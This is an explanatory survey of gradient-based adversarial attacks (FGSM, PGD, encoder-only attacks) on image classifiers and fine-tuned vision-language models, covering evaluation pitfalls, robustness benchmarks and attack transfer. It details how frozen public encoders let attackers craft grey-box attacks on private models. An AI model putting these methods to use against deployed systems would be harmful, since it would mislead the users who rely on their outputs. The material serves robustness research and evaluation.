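# Adversarial robustness of fine-tuned multimodal models to gradient-based attacks

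## What is a gradient-based attack, and what is a fine-tuned multimodal model?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. The field developed around image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. By 2014 researchers had found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make such a network misclassify it. Many of the systems that now process images are multimodal models, which take an image together with text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and answer in text. Developers usually build these models from existing parts, and the people who deploy them often fine-tune them, which means training them further on their own data. How far the results from classifiers apply to a fine-tuned multimodal model depends partly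 on how the attacks work and partly on which of the model's weights fine-tuning has changed.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the model err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines "slightly" with a distance. For an unaltered image x, a measure of distance D and a small number ε, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model gets x′ wrong. Some papers also require that the model got x right, and others accept any change of output.

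The number ε is the perturbation budget. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ∞ distance, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most four levels. Some papers write budgets as decimals. For example, the budget of 0.05 in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) is just under 13/255.

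Researchers use this limit for convenience. Real attackers may paste a sticker on a sign or replace the whole picture, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ setting matches real threats poorly. They still defend it, arguing that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones, though withstanding the small changes doesn't guarantee that it will withstand others.

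Attackers also differ in their goals. For a classifier C and an image whose true label is y, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack as one that seeks any wrong label, C(x′) ≠ y, and a targeted attack as one that seeks a label the attacker has picked, C(x′) = y*. Both goals are looser when the output is text. Zini and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful when the model's description no longer reflects the main content of the image, and a targeted attack as successful when the description fits a different image that the attacker chose beforehand. Text output also allows more targets. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives the example of a model that is shown a traffic light and must answer whether to stop or go. A classifier for that task would have two outputs, but an attacker on a multimodal model can aim for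 any word in its vocabulary, including words that the designers of the surrounding system never planned for.

### The two basic attacks

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to bring the error down. A gradient-based attack runs the same computation with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker computes how the error changes with each pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

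x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the image and y for the correct answer. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function reduces each entry to its sign, +1 or −1, so FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

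The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry because of the ℓ∞ limit. Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so changing the input by η adds about η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … to the loss, where gᵢ is the gradient's i-th entry. The limit allows each ηᵢ to take any value from −ε to ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore largest when ηᵢ is ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever gᵢ is negative, even if gᵢ is tiny.

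Away from x the linear picture gets worse, and one long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, and also the basis of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples. The update is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

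The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region if a step takes it outside. For the ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, ε is four levels and α is one level. Four upward steps bring the value to 104. A fifth would take it to 105, so the projection returns it to 104. If the gradient for that pixel changes sign, the value starts to fall. A further clip keeps all values between 0 and 255. Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at x, but the method needs the gradient at the current image xₜ, as in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025). Attackers often start PGD from several random points in the allowed region and keep the best result.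 For a targeted attack, they replace y with the chosen answer and subtract the step, so that the loss on that answer falls.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the power of such attacks with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. The gradient of the score is the list of weights, so an attacker with a budget of 4/255 (about 0.0157, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.0157 × 0.001 to the score, and together the 150,528 changes raise it by about 2.36.

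If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each input's change, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, which gives 0.0157 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. Both altered images differ from the original by exactly four levels at every value, but the aligned change moves the score 388 times as far as the random one. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, an image with a score of −1 has a 27% chance of belonging to the class. The aligned change raises that chance to 80%, while the random change leaves it at 27%.

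This is why testing a model with random noise reveals little about how it will perform against an attacker. The aligned change also grows with the number of inputs. At 336 × 336 pixels, with weights of the same size, it would be about 5.3.

For a linear scorer, FGSM is exact and PGD's extra steps don't improve on it, since the gradient is the same everywhere. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough for the argument to hold, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave linearly. PGD depends less on that conjecture because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

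### What the attacker knows

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. A white-box attacker has all of the weights. A black-box attacker has none of the target's weights and must either query the target or build the adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A grey-box attacker knows the weights of a public base model but not those of the private model fine-tuned from it. This case is common for fine-tuned models because so many of them start from weights that anyone can download.

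The same label can refer to different assumptions about an attacker's access. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), calls attackers grey-box if they have partial knowledge of the target or can query it, whereas Carlini and colleagues treat limited querying as a form of black-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists a fourth level, no-box, for attackers with no direct access. NVIDIA uses open-box and closed-box for white-box and black-box. Zini and colleagues call their setting white-box although it requires only the weights of the part that processes the image. The same attacker would be grey-box against a private model that kept a public version of that part.

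Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, even where a real attacker would know less about the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from security engineering, which holds that a defence should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

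### From image to answer

A typical multimodal model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A small network, the projector, maps these vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then processes the projected vectors and the user's text as one sequence and generates the answer.

For years the usual choice of encoder was the image half of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for texts, and each produces a single vector. In training, the encoders learn to pick out the N true pairings among the N × N possible ones in a batch of N pairs. The loss, a symmetric cross-entropy, favors high cosine similarity (a small angle)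 between the vectors of a true pair and low similarity for the N² − N false pairs. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step included more than a billion false pairs. SigLIP, the encoder in many newer models, uses a variation of the same loss. Neither loss includes a term for keeping the vectors of an image and its slightly perturbed copy similar.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the reference design for connecting such an encoder to a language model. CLIP's encoder cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. A single matrix W then converts each vector to the length of a word vector in Vicuna, an open language model, so that Vicuna receives the image as a sequence of visual tokens alongside the tokens of the question. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*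 (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced W with a two-layer network and increased the image size to 336 × 336 pixels, or 576 patches. Many robustness studies use LLaVA-1.5.

Every operation on this path is differentiable, so an attacker can apply FGSM and PGD unchanged and only has to redefine the loss. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the product of each token's probability given the image, the question and the tokens before it. The attacker uses the negative logarithm of that product as the loss L and follows its gradient back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. Attacking the encoder alone takes less computation. The attacker then changes the image to move the encoder's output vectors away from their original values, or towards those of another image. In the four open models that Zini and colleagues examined, the encoder holds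 between 1.6% and 18% of all parameters, so this saves a lot of computation.

Newer designs change how image data reaches the language model. Qwen3-VL, an open family from Alibaba, also sends features from three intermediate levels of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no encoder. Instead, one matrix multiplication, with 35 million parameters, projects patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model, which has to learn to process the visual information itself.

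### What fine-tuning changes

Developers fine-tune such a model when they join a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model, and users fine-tune it again when they adapt it to a task. Both choose which weights to update and which to freeze. Adversarial fine-tuning is a separate technique that uses adversarial examples, instead of the unaltered data used in ordinary fine-tuning, to make a pretrained model robust.

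The smallest intervention is to train only the projector. Liu and colleagues do this in LLaVA's first stage, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then train the projector and the language model together. They keep CLIP frozen throughout. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a 50-million-parameter projector was enough, without the second stage, to connect a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a language model whose 743 billion parameters all stayed frozen.

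People mostly adapt a finished model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps an original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. *OnceSelect* (2026) fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA matrices of rank 128. At that rank, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the language model has 16.8 million weights, while its pair of thin matrices has about one million. *OnceSelect* also trains the projector but keeps the CLIP encoder frozen. *Read Before You Use* (2026) trains only LoRA matrices of rank 16 in the language model of Qwen3-VL and keeps both the encoder and the projector frozen.

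A model described as fine-tuned with LoRA may or may not have a changed encoder. *OliveGemma* (2026) describes a model for recognising Mediterranean and other European food that uses LoRA in the language model. Its encoder stays frozen for 1,500 steps and then trains at a tenth of the base learning rate. But the paper reports only 23.75 million trained parameters, all in LoRA matrices, which is hard to reconcile with a fully trained encoder.

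Sources disagree on whether developers usually freeze the encoder or train it. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* says that developers build most current models by updating the encoder and the language model together, while *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes freezing the encoder as common. Developers' own reports show both practices. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describe frozen encoders, while the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) and Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describe encoders trained along with the rest of the model.

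| Model | Vision encoder | Treatment when joined to the language model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen | Liu and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B) | SigLIP, 400M parameters, tuned beforehand on visual assistant data | Frozen; all three sizes share it | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 (all but 12B) | 150M or 550M parameters | Frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
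| Gemma 4 12B | None | Patch projection learned with the whole model | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP-2, after further training | Frozen while the projector trains, then trained with all other weights | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Keye-VL | SigLIP, after further training | Frozen while the projector trains, then trained with all other weights | *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* |

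*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes InternVL3's encoder as adapted through joint training, which would place the model with the last two. Qwen3.5-Omni follows another order. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the developers keep the language model fixed in the first stage and train the connecting layers, then the encoders.

Accuracy gives developers no clear reason to choose between freezing the vision encoder and training it. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares the two options in later training of Qwen3-VL-8B and finds an average accuracy of 68.6% with the encoder frozen and 68.4% with it trained. Under a different training schedule, the averages are 66.9% frozen and 67.7% trained. *EmbeddingGemma 2* reports large gains from training the encoder, but its model produces vectors for search, not text. *Unbundling Multimodal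 Vision Encoding* (2026) finds that when developers add vision to an existing language model, an encoder trained from scratch beats a ready-made CLIP-style one, mostly on charts, text in images and questions about fine visual detail.

The choice matters much more to an attacker. If fine-tuning left the encoder frozen, anyone who downloads the base model has an exact copy of the private model's encoder. Gemma 3 uses the same encoder in three model sizes, so one copy works for all three. If fine-tuning changed the encoder, the attacker has an approximation whose quality depends on how much the encoder changed.

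### How researchers score attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is the same share under a stated attack at a stated budget. Fox and colleagues, for instance, ask two open models questions about photographs and compare their accuracy with and without a PGD attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because the attack may miss some adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the true worst case is usually intractable.

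Attack success rate is often not the complement of robust accuracy, because it can be calculated over only the questions the model answered correctly before the attack. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on clean images and 200 under attack, all of them among the original 800. Its robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75% if only the original 800 questions count, and 80% if every wrong answer counts. Free-text answers also require a way to decide what counts as wrong. Zini and colleagues use a second language model to judge whether two descriptions have the same content, so that model's errors affect the score.

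An image can have many correct captions, so researchers mostly score captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote for the same image. It compares sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole dataset, so matching "fire hydrant" raises the score much more than matching "a man on a". Higher scores are better, and good models can exceed 100 on the usual scale. Because CIDEr compares wording, a caption can lose points while remaining true, and a small drop under attack may only reflect a change of phrasing.

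## What did research on image classifiers establish about these attacks?

### Small changes are enough

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image x that would make a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label l. They measured the change r by its Euclidean length and required all pixel values of x + r to stay between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimisation method. The search succeeded on every sample and every network they tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until the classifier AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two levels of an 8-bit image.

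Random noise of similar size to an adversarial change has almost no effect on a classifier's accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in pockets of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny aligned changes add up, which implies that the direction of a change matters much more than its exact endpoint. They tested this by moving an image along the FGSM direction and recording the network's scores. Wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches of the line, which doesn't fit the idea of scattered pockets.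 FGSM is a crude attack, but with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, it made an MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. For ImageNet, the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. Increasing the budget sixteenfold therefore made little difference, as one would expect if a single long step overshoots.

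The linear explanation is in doubt. Many networks consist of piecewise linear components, so their input space divides into regions within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts the regions along a line from an image to its FGSM version. The two images lie in different regions, and the line between them crosses more regions than a line in a random direction does. This refutes the literal claim that the network is linear around the image. However, FGSM can still work when the slopes change from region to region, as long as most of them keep their sign.

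### Training against the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on adversarial examples. They gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM images as the weights changed. On MNIST, this reduced the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained instead on digits with random noise of the same budget still got 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images wrong, depending on the kind of noise. The 17.9% was measured with the same attack used in training, so it doesn't show how the network would do against a stronger one.

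Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of training without reference to any particular attack:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding, with the weights fixed, the allowed change that most increases the loss on an image. The developer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. In practice, the developer uses PGD to alter the images in each batch, then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on PGD images still fell steadily during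 training.

If the true inner maximum for an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. But PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum. For example, the highest loss PGD finds might be 0.4, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of 67%. If another point in the allowed region has a loss of 3, the probability there is only 5%, and PGD has missed an adversarial example.

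Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD usually gets close to the maximum loss. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do significantly better, and called PGD a universal first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that it uses first derivatives. If so, a network that withstands PGD would also withstand every other attack of that kind.

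This remains a conjecture supported by experiments. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss may exist where none of the random starts led. The claim also doesn't cover attacks that use other information, or perturbations outside S. Their MNIST network, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded that value.

Their CIFAR-10 results, at a budget of 8/255, show both the gain and how much the measured robustness depends on the attack:

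| Attack | Network on which the images were made | Accuracy of the PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy, also PGD-trained | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

The 45.8% figure has held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a version of this network at 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks, and a network with ordinary training at 0.0%. PGD came within two points of the best attack on record for this network.

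### When one-step training collapses

PGD training with seven steps takes eight gradient computations per batch, seven for the images and one for the weights. FGSM training takes only two and ordinary training one, but Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training gave no robustness against PGD at large perturbation budgets.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that FGSM training can work if the attack starts from a random point in the allowed region. It also named the failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images. A developer who tests only with FGSM would see accuracy rise instead. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 in which accuracy under PGD plunged around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped.

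*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to changes in the gradient. FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, so training can lower the loss at that point by curving the loss surface until the gradient at the original image points toward a harmless change. The model remains as vulnerable as before in the rest of the allowed region, and PGD can exploit this because it recomputes the gradient at every step.

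Developers can limit the damage by checking accuracy under PGD on a small batch and stopping training when it drops. FGSM training with a random start can come close to PGD training. The *Fast is better than free* network scores 43.21% on RobustBench, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' larger network. Researchers have since proposed better starting points and penalties that keep gradients consistent, though *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that this work doesn't adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

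### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and see the error. When an attack fails, either the allowed region contains no adversarial example or the attack didn't find one. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had an accuracy of 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps, but 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 starting points. The network was the same in both tests, so the shorter search missed adversarial examples for at least 3.9% of the test images.

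Gradient masking makes the error far larger. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8 before classification. A value of 99 becomes 96 and stays there under a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. But raising the value by two levels, to 101, changes the rounded value to 104. The defence has hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker can get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when running the network but ignores it when computing the gradient.

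*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 as secure against white-box attacks, but without a proof, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper developed an attack for each of three causes of masking, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines. Operations such as rounding shatter the gradient, making it missing or wrong. Randomised defences make the gradient vary from run to run, so an attacker has to average it over many runs. Defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input can make the gradient explode or vanish.

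An evaluator should suspect gradient masking when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, when random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, or when an attack stays below 100% success even with an unlimited budget. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks that succeed where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of masking, since an attacker with more information shouldn't do worse. The absence of these signs doesn't rule out masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the habit of treating a list of five such signs as a sufficient test, because the list doesn't cover every case of masking, particularly in defences that inject noise into the network.

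The better response is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence. Such an attack can still miss weaknesses when the people who built the defence also design the attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose evaluations had already included adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

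### AutoAttack and the RobustBench records

Automation can still raise the minimum standard for evaluations. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and leaves the evaluator no settings to choose. Two of them use different losses with APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

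AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Suppose a network classifies 100 images correctly and two attacks each succeed on 40 of them, with 20 images in common. Either attack alone would suggest a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they succeed on 60 images, which leaves 40%. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy reported in almost all the original evaluations it revisited. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that these evaluations covered more than 50 defended models and that most had overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

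A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack misses some weaknesses, so RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Three of its highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 belong to models that add a component to an existing robust network. In each case, the addition seems to help under AutoAttack, but the modified model does worse than the original under more careful attacks.

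| Addition | AutoAttack score | Best known attack | Original network, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore 73.71% as of April 2026, although *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists 75.28% for the best model. The record network, which was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, so an attacker can still cause errors on about a fifth of the test set that it otherwise classifies correctly. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack record from 59.56% to 59.64% in 2024, a much smaller change than the corrections in the table.

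Only a proof of robustness doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. Szegedy and colleagues suggested calculating an upper bound on how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. The product of these bounds limits how much the whole network can magnify a change, and if it is small, adversarial examples can't exist close to the original image. For AlexNet, the bounds they list for its eight layers multiply to about 790,000, which is too large to rule out adversarial examples. Later methods, including randomized smoothing, give useful guarantees but lower accuracy on clean images. One small network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of only 44.73% and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. The best known attack leaves it with 32.64%, just 0.4 percentage points above the proven figure.

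### What robustness costs

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. They attributed the drop to the more complicated decision boundary that robustness requires. A robust network has to keep every image in a box around each original on the correct side of the boundary, not only the original itself. Small MNIST networks couldn't learn such a boundary and gave the same answer for every image under PGD training, although they learned the task normally from unaltered images.

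Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, lowering a large network's error from 1.14% to 0.78%. But robust models normally lose clean accuracy, as Bunzel found when he compared 186 of them on RobustBench with ordinarily trained models. Where he could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of exactly the same architecture, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. These averages may understate the loss, because the ImageNet reference figures come from older training recipes and many of the robust models had extra training data.

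Bunzel also compares the robust models with the best ordinary classifier of any design. For the ten most robust ImageNet models, the gap is 13.1 points. But the best ordinary classifier also differs in size and architecture, so adversarial training doesn't account for the whole gap.

Developers can partly choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, correctly classifies 95.19% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under the best known attack. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of the record-holding model, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

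### How well attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in their first experiments. To see whether the training data mattered, they split MNIST's training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then altered test images just enough to fool one of the first-half networks every time. The other first-half network misclassified 26.2% of these images. The second-half network, which was the same size as the fooled one, misclassified only 5.9%, up from about 2% on clean images. When they enlarged the perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused error rates below 3%.

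A minimal perturbation may not fool a second network, because it barely crosses the first network's boundary and the second network's boundary lies in a slightly different place. FGSM uses the full perturbation allowed, so its images transfer better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve MNIST networks, whose combined error was 91.1% on FGSM images designed to fool all twelve and still 87.9% on images designed to fool only one.

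Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn roughly the same linear function from the same task. They tested this by giving adversarial examples made on a deep network to a simple linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure for the deep network and the RBF network was 54.3%. The result supports the proposal, but Goodfellow and colleagues accept that the proposal doesn't explain every shared mistake.

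How well adversarial images transfer to a robust network depends heavily on which network was used to make them. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, attacks made on a copy with ordinary training lowered the robust network's accuracy by 1.3 points, while attacks made on a copy with the same robust training lowered it by 23.1. An evaluator who tests a robust model only with images made on ordinary models will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

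### Six claims to test on multimodal models

All of these results come from classifiers. They support six claims that may or may not hold for models that answer in text:

1. Changes too small to notice are enough to cause errors, provided the attacker finds them with gradients.
2. PGD is a much stronger test than FGSM, above all for models trained against FGSM.
3. Adversarial training gives real robustness, at a cost in computation and usually in clean accuracy.
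4. Failed attacks can mislead, even when they come from a standard set such as AutoAttack.
5. Adversarial examples transfer between models, more easily when the perturbation is large and the two models had similar training.
6. Only certification proves robustness, and only for the perturbations that the proof covers.

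## What happens when the same attacks are run on a model that answers in text?

FGSM, PGD and APGD work on a multimodal model that answers in text once the attacker replaces the classifier's loss, which depends on the probability of a single label, with a loss that covers the whole answer. The model generates that answer one token at a time, running again with each new token added to its input.

### A loss for a whole answer

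Attackers mostly reuse the loss that developers minimise when they train these models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it for an image x, a prompt p and an answer y of T tokens:

L(θ; x, p, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p)

The sum is over tokens 1 to T, and each term is the negative log-probability of one token given the image, the prompt and all earlier tokens of the answer. In an untargeted attack, y is a correct answer, and the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes L(θ; x + δ, p, y). In a targeted attack, y is the text the attacker wants, and the attacker minimizes the loss.

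Suppose an image shows two brown dogs and the correct answer has three tokens. With invented probabilities, an untargeted attack might have this effect:

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| brown | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| dogs | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Whole answer | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.034 | 3.38 |

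Most of the increase comes from the second token. If the model always picks the most probable token, the answer still begins with "two", but another word, perhaps "grey" with a probability of 0.60, replaces "brown". The 0.40 for "dogs" is its probability after "two brown", which the model no longer produces. The next word after "two grey" might be "dogs" or "elephants", and the loss does not show which. The loss guides the search, but researchers have to run the model and read its answer to find out whether the attack worked.

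A targeted attack can greatly reduce the loss and still fail to produce the target text. For example, an attacker who wants "three white cats" might raise the probabilities of those tokens from 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30. The loss falls from 11.5 to 1.4, but if "dogs" has a probability of 0.60 in the third position, the model answers "three white dogs".

### Attacking the encoder alone

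An attack on the encoder alone uses a loss that measures how far the encoder's output moves. If f(x) stands for the vectors that the encoder produces from x, Zini and colleagues use the mean squared difference D in two ways:

- Untargeted: make D( f(x + δ), f(x) ) as large as possible.
- Targeted: make D( f(x + δ), f(x′) ) as small as possible, where x′ is a different image.

Neither loss includes a prompt or an answer. The untargeted search can't start at the original image, because D is at its minimum of zero there and its gradient is also zero. Zini and colleagues avoid this by first adding Gaussian noise with a scale of one millionth.

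The effect of an attack also depends on which of the encoder's output vectors it targets. CLIP's encoder produces a patch token for each patch and a class token, which summarises the image and is compared with text. Language models in the LLaVA design receive the patch tokens. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore targets the patch tokens directly, lowering the cosine similarity between their clean and perturbed versions. An attack on the class token changes the patch tokens only as a side effect. Mei and colleagues derive that, for a change of the same size in the attacked vectors, a class-token attack changes the language model's input by at most about 3/√n times as much as a patch-token attack, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%.

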